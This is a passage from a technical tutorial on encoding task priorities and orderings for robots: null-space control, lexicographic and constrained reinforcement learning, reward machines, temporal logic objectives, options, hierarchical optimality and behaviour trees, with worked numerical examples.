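"Higher" also has a different meaning here. Brooks's higher layers add more specific abilities and can override the lower ones, so the override does not make avoiding collisions the top priority. The robot stayed safe because Avoid accounted for the repelling forces and another module in the lowest layer could still stop the robot if something was directly ahead. A badly designed upper layer could have steered the robot towards an obstacle.

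In return, the robot needed no precise model and worked with roughly calibrated sonar. Brooks reports that the robot ran for several hours under the lowest layer without a collision, though he adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. Behaviour trees, a later method, also let a robot switch between behaviours.

### Dependence on a model and on the present moment

A null-space controller protects the main task only as well as its model describes the robot. The hips of the real TALOS bend slightly, and its joint sensors cannot measure this, so its feet can be up to 5 cm from where the controller calculates them to be. Giving the feet top priority doesn't correct the error, because the controller then tracks the wrong position. With the strict controller, the robot kept its balance when people pushed it, but it completed a straight walk with 20 cm steps only once.

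Torque control depends on the model even more. In a simple posture test of the weighted torque controller, gains that had worked in simulation were too high for the real TALOS. The robot jammed the gears in its waist and right shoulder, and the team had to send it back to the manufacturer. However, *Momentum Control with Hierarchical Inverse Dynamics on a Torque-Controlled Humanoid* (2014) reports a strict controller that ran 1,000 times a second on a real humanoid and recovered from pushes despite an inaccurate model. In *Experimental Comparison of Whole-Body Control Formulations for Humanoid Robots* (2025), Sovukluk, Zambella and colleagues still regard robustness to friction, sensor noise and unexpected disturbances as something to test on hardware.

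These controllers also rank tasks only at each instant. Suppose the Panda's target is directly behind the cube, the first task is to avoid the cube, and the second is to move the hand straight towards the target. The hand stops in front of the cube, because a detour would mean moving sideways or backwards, which the second task does not allow. The arm obeys the priority order in every control cycle, but the hand never reaches the target. To get there, the robot needs either a path around the cube, supplied by someone, or a policy that applies the priorities to the return of the whole run.

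## Priorities and constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can apply a priority order to the return of a whole run, so the arm can learn to move away from its target to get round the cube. It can also maximise one return while keeping the expected number of collisions below a limit. These two approaches can lead to different policies.

### Priorities as nested sets of policies

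Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π on the most important subtask, J₂(π) its expected return on the next one, and so on. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start with the set Π₀ of all policies and narrow it one subtask at a time. The set Πᵢ contains the policies π in Πᵢ₋₁ for which

max Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ,

where the maximum covers all policies π′ in Πᵢ₋₁. The number εᵢ is the slack for subtask i. A policy solves the task if it belongs to the last set.

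In the earlier example of the arm's four policies, J₁ is minus the expected number of collisions and J₂ is the return for arriving. With no slack, Π₁ contains the two detours and standing still. Of these, the detour round the side has the highest J₂, at 4.5. With ε₁ = 0.1, Π₁ also contains a policy that goes round the side in nine runs out of ten and straight through the cube in the other. This policy has a higher J₂ than the safe detour, at 4.7, so it is preferred.

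The example shows that a learner will use up the slack whenever this helps a lower-priority subtask. Slack therefore doesn't work as a safety margin, and the designer has to be willing to accept the loss it allows. But she doesn't need to know in advance how safe the arm can be, because the definition measures the loss from the best achievable result.

### Filtering actions one subtask at a time

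No algorithm can check every policy, but it can check the actions in each state. Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published a method of this kind without slack in 1998, and Skalse and colleagues generalised it. Their learner keeps one Q-function for each subtask and chooses an action as follows:

1. It keeps the actions whose Q₁ is within τ of the highest.
2. Of these, it keeps the actions whose Q₂ is within τ of the highest that remains.
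3. It continues through the other subtasks and picks at random from what is left.

Now and then it tries a completely random action instead, and it does this less often as training goes on.

Without slack, choosing actions state by state in this way still gives an optimal policy. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite problem with discounting, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always takes an action whose list of optimal Q-values ranks highest in the priority order.

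After each step from state s to state s′, *lexicographic Q-learning* updates each Q-function by

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)].

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum covers only the actions a′ that the higher subtasks permit in s′. Suppose the cube stands between the arm and its target. If the maximum covered all actions, Q₂ would give a high value to moving close to the cube, as though the arm could push through it. With the restriction, Q₂ reflects the detour that the arm must make.

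Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a policy that is optimal under the strict priority. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 (or runs that always end), suitable learning rates, and that every action is tried infinitely often in every state. The slack τ must also be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the Q-values of any two actions in a state. Taken literally, no slack can meet this last condition when two actions tie, because their difference is zero, yet the second subtask has a choice only when actions tie. The proof still works if the condition applies only to actions whose Q-values differ, which is probably what they meant.

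The slack has to be positive because learned Q-values are never exact. Two equally safe actions may have estimates of −0.100 and −0.101, and a learner without slack would discard the second action even if that action reached the target much sooner. It is harder to keep the slack below its upper limit because a designer rarely knows the smallest difference before training.

Skalse and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for any slack. A permitted action costs at most τ on the first step, at most γτ on the second after discounting, and so on. The total loss on the first subtask is at most

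τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.1 allows a loss of 10, which is as much as the whole reward for reaching the target. For example, if one action gives a reward of 0.1 at every step and another gives none, a policy that always takes the second stays within the slack at each step but loses 10 in total.

If each collision carries a penalty of 10, a slack of 0.1 permits an action that adds a 1% risk of collision. An arm that took such an action at each of 100 steps would hit the cube in 63% of runs. To keep the total loss below a given limit, the designer must set the slack to that limit multiplied by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.5 requires a slack of 0.005 per step.

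The same bound holds for the second subtask, because slack on the first only widens the choice of actions for the second. It doesn't hold for the third, because the wider choice may lead the learner to an action that is slightly better for the second subtask but very bad for the third. A strict order would have excluded that action at the first step.

### Letting the algorithm find the weight

Lexicographic Q-learning compares all the actions in a state, which is impossible for a robot arm whose command consists of nine continuous numbers. Policy-gradient methods avoid this comparison by adjusting the parameters θ of a policy, usually the weights of a neural network, to raise its expected return.

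Skalse and colleagues have a version for these methods as well. With two subtasks, it improves J₁ until it reaches some level k₁, then maximises J₂(θ) subject to J₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − τ. To do this, it combines the objective and the condition in a *Lagrangian*,

L(θ, λ) = J₂(θ) + λ[J₁(θ) − k₁ + τ],

where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. The algorithm changes θ to increase L. It raises λ when the first subtask falls below the permitted level and lowers λ when there is room to spare.

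In the earlier example, the arm could save s seconds by passing closer to the cube, at a collision risk of s². With a weight of λ on collisions, the best saving was 1/(2λ) seconds. If the slack is a risk of 0.0001, the arm may save 0.01 seconds, and λ settles at 50. If the slack is 0.00000001, λ settles at 5,000. With no slack, λ would have to grow without limit, so the method needs a positive slack, although it can shrink the slack towards zero during training.

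The multiplier plays the same role as the weight on collisions in a weighted sum. At any moment the algorithm is following a weighted sum, but it keeps changing the weight until the loss on the first subtask matches the slack the designer chose.

With more subtasks, Skalse and colleagues update the policy for all of them at once, because learning each one fully before starting the next would be slow. They use smaller learning rates for the lower subtasks, so that learning on each higher subtask has nearly settled relative to the slower updates below it. They prove that the result is as good as the underlying algorithm allows. If that algorithm finds only a local optimum for one reward, the policy is only a local optimum for the priority order too. They also state that their methods do not guarantee safety while the robot is still learning.

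### How PSQD forbids actions

Rietz and colleagues' method, *prioritized soft Q-decomposition* (PSQD), filters continuous actions. It builds on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for acting at random. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The bonus helps because a learner that had learned only one way to avoid the cube would have no choice of actions left for reaching the target.

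An indicator marks which actions the first subtask permits:

c₁(s, a) = 1 if max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ ε₁, and 0 otherwise.

If the probability of each action is proportional to c₁(s, a) × exp(Q₂(s, a)), the arm never takes a forbidden action and otherwise follows the second subtask. This product equals exp(ln c₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)), so the combined Q-function is

Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a).

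The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a permitted action keeps its value from the second subtask. The logarithm approaches minus infinity as its argument approaches 0, so a forbidden action has a value of minus infinity and a probability of zero. With more subtasks, the sum has one such logarithm for each subtask except the last.

The table applies this, with a slack of 0.5, to an arm near the cube that can detour, graze the cube or go straight through. Q₁ measures contact and Q₂ measures time.

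| Action | Q₁ | Loss on Q₁ | Q₂ | PSQD: ln c₁ + Q₂ | Q₁ + Q₂ | Q₁ + 10 × Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −0.1 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5.1 | −50.1 |
| Graze | −0.3 | 0.2 | −4 | −4 | −4.3 | −40.3 |
| Straight | −8 | 7.9 | −2 | −∞ | −10 | −28 |

PSQD forbids going straight, then chooses to graze the cube 73% of the time and to make the detour 27% of the time. Grazing also has the highest plain sum. But if the designer measures time in tenths of a second instead, Q₂ becomes ten times larger and going straight has the highest sum. PSQD still forbids going straight, however large Q₂ becomes.

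The scale of Q₁ still matters. If it became ten times larger while the slack stayed at 0.5, grazing would lose 2 instead of 0.2 and PSQD would forbid it. With a fixed slack, only the lowest-priority subtask is insensitive to the scale of its reward, although Rietz and colleagues describe tasks with priorities as insensitive to the scale of the rewards.

PSQD learns in stages:

1. The robot learns each subtask separately, as if the others did not exist.
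2. The algorithm fixes Q₁ and uses it to work out which actions are permitted.
3. It retrains Q₂ with only the permitted actions. In the update, it replaces the usual maximum over next actions with ln Σ exp(Q₂(s′, a′)), a smoother version of the maximum, and sums over permitted actions only. (For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral.)
4. It fixes Q₂ and retrains Q₃ with the actions that both higher subtasks permit, and so on.

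To choose among continuous actions, the algorithm samples actions from the policies it has already learned, discards the forbidden ones and weights the rest by exp(Q₂). It can retrain on data from the first stage, without moving the robot again, after removing every step with a forbidden action.

The separately learned Q-functions can be combined without the third stage. But the values in Q₂ are then still calculated as if the arm could go through the cube, so the arm may get stuck in front of it, much as it does with a null-space controller. In a test by Rietz and colleagues, a simulated agent without retraining never hit an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U, but it sometimes drove into the hollow and stayed there.

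The stages also resolve direct conflicts. Suppose the first subtask rewards moving left, the second moving right and the third moving up. If the learner filtered actions using the separately learned Q-functions, the first two subtasks might permit no action in common. After retraining, PSQD measures the second subtask's slack from its best action among those the first permits, so at least one action always remains for the third.

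Rietz and colleagues prove that the retraining converges to the best policy among permitted actions when there are finitely many actions and the values are stored exactly in tables. With neural networks, the filter is only as accurate as the learned Q₁. Rietz and colleagues call PSQD a safe framework for learning and exploration, which is fair for the later stages if Q₁ is accurate. But the robot first has to learn to avoid the cube with no restrictions on its actions, so a real robot would hit the cube while learning.

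### PSQD's reward and the theorem against it

Rietz and colleagues say they are the first to show that priority problems of this kind can be *scalarised*, or turned into a single reward. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward can reproduce a strict priority, except in degenerate cases. The two results don't conflict, because they are about different kinds of reward.

With two subtasks, PSQD's single reward is

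r(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + r₂(s, a).

The reward equals the ordinary reward for the second subtask if the action is permitted and minus infinity if not. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers real-valued rewards, so it doesn't apply to a reward that can be minus infinity. Replacing minus infinity with a finite penalty would bring back the weighted sum, in which a large enough gain in speed can offset a collision.

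The infinite penalty makes the right policies optimal, but it does not rank the others correctly. A policy that takes a forbidden action once in a million runs and one that takes it in every run both have an expected return of minus infinity, so the reward ranks them equally. A strict priority would rank the first higher. Among policies that never take a forbidden action, the reward depends only on the second subtask and does not reflect differences in safety within the slack.

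Most importantly, the designer can't write this reward down before training. The indicator c₁ depends on Q₁, which the robot has to learn in a particular environment, so rearranging the workbench changes the reward. This fits Shakerinava and colleagues' remark that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. PSQD's scalarisation is useful for computing a policy, but the designer still has to specify two rewards, an order and a slack.

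### Removing conflicts between gradients

In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the priorities to each policy update. For every subtask i, they estimate the gradient gᵢ, the direction of parameter change that raises Jᵢ fastest. A small step of size α in a direction d changes Jᵢ by about α times the dot product gᵢ·d. If gᵢ·d is zero or positive, the step doesn't harm subtask i, to a first approximation.

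The method searches for the direction d closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority subtask that satisfies gᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every subtask. Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Following g₂ would lower J₁, because g₁·g₂ = −2. The closest allowed direction is (0, 1), which leaves J₁ unchanged and raises J₂ at a rate of 1. Adding the two gradients would give (−1, 1), which raises J₂ at a rate of 3 but lowers J₁ at a rate of 1.

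With several subtasks, removing the conflicts one after another gives a harmless direction, but not always the one closest to the original. Qiu and colleagues find the closest one with Dykstra's algorithm, which goes through the conflicts repeatedly and keeps track of what it has removed. With few subtasks, this was up to 20 times faster than general-purpose solvers.

If g₂ points opposite to g₁, every step that helps one subtask harms the other, and the method would stop learning. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues choose a random number N between 1 and the number of subtasks before each update, and ignore all subtasks below the Nth. If the best direction is still zero, they reduce N by one and try again. When N is 1, the policy follows g₁. Choosing N at random also gives the top subtasks regular chances to improve, since otherwise the method might only keep them from getting worse.

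Qiu and colleagues object that earlier methods require slacks tuned to the scale of the rewards. Their method uses zero slack by default, which forbids any update that makes the current policy worse on a higher-priority subtask. With the nested sets, slack instead limits how much worse a policy can be than the best policy.

The theoretical guarantee covers only updates without a conflict. It ensures that every subtask improves if the step size is at most 2gᵢ·d/(Lᵢ‖d‖²) for each subtask i, where Lᵢ limits how sharply Jᵢ can curve. But once the method has removed a conflict with subtask i, gᵢ·d is zero, so the guarantee allows only a step size of zero. Poor gradient estimates can also weaken a constraint. If no run in a batch touches the cube, the estimated gradient for avoiding it may be close to zero and so rule out almost no updates.

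### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with additional costs C₁, …, C_k and a limit dᵢ for each. The task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i,

where J_R is the expected return and J_Cᵢ the expected total of cost i. The mathematician Eitan Altman wrote the standard book on these problems in 1999. Many algorithms solve them with the Lagrangian

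L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λᵢ[J_Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ],

and raise λᵢ whenever cost i exceeds its limit.

This is nearly the same procedure as the Lagrangian for priorities. A designer who knew that the lowest possible expected number of collisions was 0.02 could replace a priority with a slack of 0.01 with a constraint with a limit of 0.03. The designer has to set a constraint's limit in advance, whereas with a priority the algorithm first finds out what is achievable and then adds the slack. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend priorities for a designer who wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe that is.

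Constraints also have no order among themselves. If the arm can't both stay clear of the cube and keep its motors below a certain temperature, a constrained problem with both limits has no solution and doesn't specify which limit matters more. If the subtasks are ordered and avoiding the cube comes first, the arm stays clear of the cube and keeps its motors as cool as it can while doing so.

Shakerinava and colleagues contrast optimal policies under constraints with those under strict priorities. A constraint can require the best policy to act at random. Suppose the designer limits the risk of collision to 1%, and a robot arm can take either a 3-second route with a 2% risk or a 4-second route with a 0.01% risk. The best policy takes each route about half the time and averages about 3.5 seconds. A policy that always took the same route would either be slower or break the limit.

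In the second, the best policy depends on where runs start. Suppose half the runs now start in a cramped corner, where the risk is 2% whatever the arm does. These runs alone bring the average risk to 1%, so in the other half the arm must take a route with no risk, even though nothing about those runs has changed.

Neither problem arises under a strict priority without slack. The policy that pushed through the cube in one run out of ten was allowed because the slack applied to the whole return, and a constraint would have allowed it too. Setting the slack on each action, as in lexicographic Q-learning, avoids the problem. Once the permitted actions in each state are fixed, the second subtask is an ordinary decision problem with fewer actions, which has a deterministic solution that works from every start. However, small losses can add up over a run.

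### When the top goal is out of reach

Suppose a conveyor belt knocks parts into the arm in 2% of runs, whatever the arm does, and the designer has limited collisions to 0.01% of runs. No policy meets this constraint, so the multiplier on collisions rises at every update and the reward for reaching the target has less and less influence. A priority order still has a solution, because it requires only the lowest achievable collision rate, which is 2% here. The arm can reach for its target as long as it doesn't add to the risk.

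However, the learner can't tell an impossible goal from one it has failed to learn. Skalse and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated car crossing an intersection in dense traffic, with avoiding collisions as the first subtask and reaching the destination as the second. With every algorithm, the car collided about as often as one that acted at random but still got better at reaching the destination, a result Skalse and colleagues call failing gracefully.

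A designer who put safety first might disagree, and would probably rather have the car stay where it was. The priority methods treated the poor collision level they had reached as the best available and went on to the next objective. RCPO, an algorithm for constrained problems, did much the same in this test. But with a constraint, the designer can at least compare the collisions with a limit she chose beforehand and see that the car has failed.

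### When the top goal leaves no freedom

If only one policy is best for the first subtask, the other subtasks have no effect under a strict priority. Whether this happens depends largely on how the designer writes the first reward. In one navigation task, Rietz and colleagues penalise an agent for being near an obstacle, and the penalty shrinks with distance but never reaches zero. Moving further away is then always slightly better, so without slack the agent can do little else. In their arm task, the penalty is 10 if any joint is inside the forbidden volume and zero otherwise. All policies that stay outside the volume tie, so even without slack the agent has many policies to choose from for the other subtasks.

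A constraint on safety cost leaves room to pursue other objectives as long as the limit is above the lowest achievable cost. The constraint then doesn't reward the arm for being safer than the limit requires. If the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, the constraint is as restrictive as a strict priority.

### Choosing the slack

Rietz and colleagues tested different slack values in the navigation task, where the agent has to get past the obstacle to reach a goal, and averaged the results of five training runs for each value.

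| Slack on avoiding the obstacle | Result |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Avoids the obstacle, but makes no progress on reaching the goal |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Avoids the obstacle almost as well and gets much better at reaching the goal |
| 3.98, 10 or 100 | Reaches the goal quickly by going through the obstacle |

The slack applies to learned Q-values, which depend on the discount factor, the randomness bonus and the network's errors as well as the reward. A slack of 3.98 may therefore not rule out collisions, even though the penalty for touching the obstacle in this task is at least 10 per step. Rietz and colleagues recommend looking at the learned Q-function in important states and choosing a slack that excludes the unwanted actions there. When there are too many actions to plot, the designer can sample some and look at the spread of their values.

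In the example of the three actions, any slack from 0.2 up to almost 7.9 permits grazing and forbids going straight. This wide range makes it easy to choose a slack, but the range may be much narrower in other states, and a single slack has to work in all of them. Skalse and colleagues allow the slack to vary, for instance as a fixed percentage of the best Q-value in each state. A percentage adapts to the scale of the reward, but it fails wherever the arm can avoid the cube completely, because the best value there is zero and so the slack is zero too.

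A limit in a constrained problem is easier to choose because it is in units the designer understands. If the cost counts collisions without discounting, a limit of one collision in 10,000 runs means the same for every robot and every discount factor. A slack on the whole return can have this advantage too, but a slack on each action can't, and the designer has to recheck it whenever she changes the reward or retrains the network.

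## Subtasks ordered in time

Priority orders apply to subtasks that the robot pursues at the same time. Many tasks also have an order in time, such as "grasp the peg, insert it, then wipe the table", so the right action depends on what the robot has already done. Suppose inserting the peg leaves dust too fine for the camera to see. With the peg in the hole and a cloth in its hand, the robot should wipe if it hasn't wiped since the insertion, and stop if it has. Its camera image and joint angles can be identical in both cases, so a reward based on them alone cannot specify the task.

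The current state contains some of the history, since a peg in the hole shows that the robot has inserted it. But the final scene looks the same whether the robot inserted the peg before wiping, as instructed, or after.

### Reward machines

A reward machine supplies the missing memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it with five ingredients:

- a finite set of machine states, with a start state u₀ and, for tasks that end, one or more final states
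- events, which are facts the robot can detect, such as "peg held"
- a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which lists the events that are true when action a takes the robot from state s to state s′
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events
- a reward function for each machine state.

In the simplest machines, the reward is just a number attached to each transition. The peg task needs three machine states and an end.

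| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: nothing done | peg held | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁: peg in the hand | peg dropped | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: peg in the hand | peg in hole | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂: peg inserted | table wiped | end | 1 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and the reward is zero. Wiping the table in u₀ or u₁ therefore earns no reward, and the robot has to wipe it again after the insertion.

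The reward is Markov for the pair (s, u), though not for the robot's state s alone. After action a, the next state s′ depends only on s and a. The next machine state, δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward depend only on u and the transition (s, a, s′). Any standard algorithm can then learn a policy that chooses actions based on both s and u.

The reward machine makes the problem larger, here by tripling the number of states. If a robot has to do n jobs in any order, the reward machine must track which ones are done, which takes 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten jobs. A reward machine also has a fixed amount of memory. It can require three wipes, but not one wipe for each time the robot has dropped the peg, because that number has no upper limit.

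The learner can use the machine to learn about more than one subtask from a single step. Suppose the robot passes the cloth over the table before it has touched the peg. This earns nothing in u₀, but under the machine's rules the same movement would have completed the task in u₂, so the learner can store it as experience of u₂ too. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this extra experience still converges to an optimal policy, and it learned faster in their tests.

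They also derive shaping terms from the machine. They first calculate each machine state's value as if the robot could make any event happen at will. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are 0.81 for u₀, 0.9 for u₁ and 1 for u₂. They use minus these values as the potential, which gives the robot a reward of 0.081 for every step it stays in u₀, 0.09 in u₁ and 0.1 in u₂. This potential has the opposite sign from the ideal one described earlier. As a result, in their example of a robot that must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations, breaking one ends the run but gives an immediate reward of 0.9. The shaping doesn't change the best policy, but reversing the sign would turn that reward into a penalty of 0.9, which seems more helpful to a learner.

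### Temporal logic and its translation into rewards

A designer can also write the task in *linear temporal logic* (LTL) and let software build the machine. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has the operators X (at the next step), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). The peg task becomes

F(held and F(inserted and F wiped)),

and adding "and G not contact" forbids touching the cube. The robot should maximise the probability that a run satisfies the formula. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method:

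1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it.
2. Combine the automaton's states with the robot's, as with a reward machine.
3. Attach rewards to the transitions so that a high return roughly matches acceptance.
4. Run a standard learning algorithm.

The third step is delicate because a discounted return depends on time as well as on success. Suppose a careful insertion always works but takes 200 time steps, while a hurried one takes 20 and permanently jams the peg half the time. If success earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the careful policy has a return of 0.14 and the hurried one 0.41. Raising the factor to 0.999 gives the careful policy the higher return, 0.82 against 0.49. But if the careful insertion took 1,000 time steps, its return would be 0.37, again lower than the hurried policy's.

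Alur and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. Even for "eventually reach the goal", no reward machine with discounted rewards is correct for every set of transition probabilities. This remains true when the reward can depend on the whole history. A designer who knows roughly how long a careful insertion takes can still choose a discount factor that works for her robot.

Averaging the reward over an endless run removes the dependence on time for this formula. The machine gives a reward of 0 at each step until the robot reaches the goal and 1 at each step from then on, so the expected average equals the probability of success. The same approach works for "always stay safe", but not for recurring tasks such as "wipe the table again and again". *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that always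 makes progress every ten steps with one that either makes progress at every step or never makes any, with a 50% chance of each. The reliable policy satisfies the formula more often, but with a reward of 1 for each instance of progress, it averages 0.1 per step while the risky policy averages 0.5.

Alur and colleagues proved that no machine built from the formula alone can avoid this, but left open whether one tailored to the robot's states and actions could. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) presents such a translation into average rewards, which lets a robot learn an optimal policy in the limit of endless training.

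The type of automaton matters too. In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed rewards based on *Rabin automata*, which can list several alternative ways to satisfy a formula. Their method picks one alternative in advance and rewards only that. Hahn and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robot on a grid of four cells must settle forever in either of two good cells and never enter a bad one. Every move from its starting cell leads to a good cell, so it can always succeed by moving once and staying there. But if only one of the good cells is rewarded, a robot that lands in the other does better to leave, and it may then enter the bad cell. When each move is equally likely to go either way, the robot fails a third of the time.

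Hahn and colleagues instead use *limit-deterministic Büchi automata*, in which a run succeeds if it makes certain "accepting" transitions infinitely often. After each of these transitions, the training environment moves the robot to an artificial success state with probability 1 − ζ. A robot that keeps making accepting transitions is certain to reach this state. But a robot that makes 20 of them and then gets stuck may also reach it, with probability 88% if ζ is 0.9, 18% if it is 0.99 and 0.2% if it is 0.9999. In a finite environment, some value of ζ below 1 is always high enough, but the designer can't calculate it without knowing the environment. With ζ at 0.9999, the robot also has to make 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives any reward. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a family of methods like this one,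 which are exactly right only in a limit that their parameters never reach.

Even with a correct reward, the designer would not know when to stop training. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, imagine a robot with two actions that usually do nothing. One occasionally leads to the goal and the other to a trap, each with probability p. Until the robot sees either outcome, it can only guess which action is which. If p is one in a million, 1,000 attempts give it a 0.1% chance of finding out. Since p could be smaller still, no finite number of attempts guarantees a nearly optimal policy. They prove that such a guarantee exists only for formulas whose truth can be determined within a fixed number of steps.

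For many robot tasks, a deadline avoids these difficulties. If the robot must finish the peg task within 60 seconds, every run succeeds or fails within a fixed number of steps, and the expected undiscounted return of a reward machine that gives 1 for finishing equals the probability of success. With a deadline, the state must include the time left. Endless tasks such as patrolling have no natural deadline and still need the more elaborate translations.

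### Options

A reward machine specifies what the robot should achieve at each stage, but the robot still has to learn the whole task as one large problem. A designer can also give the robot separate skills and have it choose among them. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) calls such a skill an *option* and defines it by an *initiation set* I of states in which it can start, a policy π, and a termination condition β(s), the probability that it stops in state s.

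| Option | Can start when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | the peg is within reach | the peg is in the hand, or 10 seconds have passed |
| Insert | the peg is in the hand | the peg is in the hole, or the robot drops it |
| Wipe | the peg is in the hole | the cloth has covered the table |

The initiation sets already impose most of the order, because the robot can't start insertion with an empty hand. They also limit the states in which each policy has to work. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a docking skill that a programmer defines only for places where the robot can see its charger.

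A higher-level policy picks an option, waits until it stops and picks the next. We can't predict the robot's next action from its state alone, because the action also depends on which option is running. Options therefore add memory, much as a reward machine does. The ten-second limit in the table needs even more memory, because the option must keep track of when it started.

Sutton and colleagues define a chain of two options so that the robot skips the second if the first stops in a state where the second can't start. After a failed grasp, a robot following a fixed chain would therefore skip both the insertion and the wiping. *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) notes that much research on discovering options has ignored the initiation set, the states where an option can start, because it is hard to learn from data.

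### Two kinds of best policy

Suppose the robot can grasp the peg by its lower end in 2 seconds or by its upper end in 3. Insertion takes another 4 seconds if the robot holds the upper end, but is impossible if it holds the lower end, because its fingers cover the part that has to go into the hole. If the grasping skill loses 1 point per second until the peg is in the hand, its best policy is to grasp the lower end. The robot then fails to insert the peg, even if its insertion skill is as good as possible.

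Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy, which differ in this example. A *hierarchically optimal* policy has the highest return among all policies that the hierarchy permits, and here it grasps the upper end. In a *recursively optimal* policy, which here grasps the lower end, each subtask's policy is best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

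Neither is necessarily the best policy overall. A two-armed robot might save time by fetching the cloth with one hand while inserting the peg with the other, but a hierarchy that runs one skill at a time rules this out, however well the robot learns.

In Dietterich's example, a robot must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, with a penalty of 1 per move. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. A robot that stands 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower one takes the lower door if its subtask is simply to leave the room, so it needs 8 moves to reach the goal instead of 6.

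A good reason to accept recursive optimality anyway is that the robot can learn each subtask without knowing what comes before or after, so it can reuse one grasping skill in many tasks. It also learns much faster because it can ignore whatever doesn't matter to the subtask, such as the state of the table while it is grasping.

Toro Icarte and colleagues had the same problem when they trained one option for each transition of a reward machine. Their coffee robot learned to go to the nearest coffee machine even when going to another would have made the whole trip shorter. A simulated running robot that had to shuttle between two points reached each point at full speed and overshot, whereas a policy trained on the return of the whole task slowed down before each turn. Both approaches used the same reward machine, so the problem came from learning each transition separately.

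### Making one skill end where the next can start

The designer can correct a short-sighted subtask by giving it an extra reward that depends on where it ends. In the two-door example, Dietterich sets this reward to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one, which is the total reward for the rest of the journey from each door. The best exit for the subtask is then also the best one for the whole task. For the peg, the designer could use −4 for the upper end and −100 for the lower end, so that the lower grasp scores −102 and the upper one −7.

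These numbers are hard to guess until someone has solved the rest of the task. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin showed in 1995 that an algorithm can start with guesses, solve all the subtasks, update the guesses and repeat until it finds the hierarchically optimal policy. But solving the subtasks repeatedly can take as long as solving the whole task at once. Dietterich therefore uses a simpler rule in his experiments, giving a good ending 0 and every other ending a fixed penalty such as −100. In the peg task, the designer would count only a grasp by the upper end as good.

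Small mistakes in this rule can be serious. Suppose the insertion skill stops when the peg is in the hole or on the table, and the designer forgets to penalise the second ending. Dropping the peg is the quickest way to finish, so the robot grasps the peg, drops it and grasps it again, forever. Dietterich describes the same kind of loop in the two-room example and warns that such bugs are hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

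*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which also covers hierarchical learning, explains that a programmer can also remedy this by making relevant facts about the wider task an input to the subtask. For example, a grasping skill can learn different grasps for inserting an object and handing it over if it receives the next step as an input and its reward reflects that step. Adding inputs makes the skill harder to learn and less general, so this makes sense only for facts that matter.

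Skills can also fail to connect because the robot has never practised from the state where the previous skill left it. If the insertion skill trained only with upright pegs, it may fail when the grasp tilts the peg by a few degrees, even though insertion is physically possible. One solution is to train each skill from a wider range of starting states, but each skill adds variation to the states it ends in, so the range keeps growing along the chain. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) instead trains each skill to end in states that suit the next one. A second neural network learns to distinguish the end states of one skill from good starting states for the next, and the first skill earns more reward the less the network can tell them apart. The paper tests this method on two furniture-assembly tasks.

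### Behaviour trees

Many engineers write the sequence directly as a *behaviour tree*, a method that came to robotics from video games. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a textbook, explains how it works. The root sends out a regular signal called a *tick*, which travels down the tree to the leaves. A leaf either checks a condition or carries out an action, and it reports success, failure or, for an action in progress, "running". The nodes in between decide where the tick goes:

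- A *sequence* node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A *fallback* node also goes from left to right, but stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. It fails only if all of them fail.

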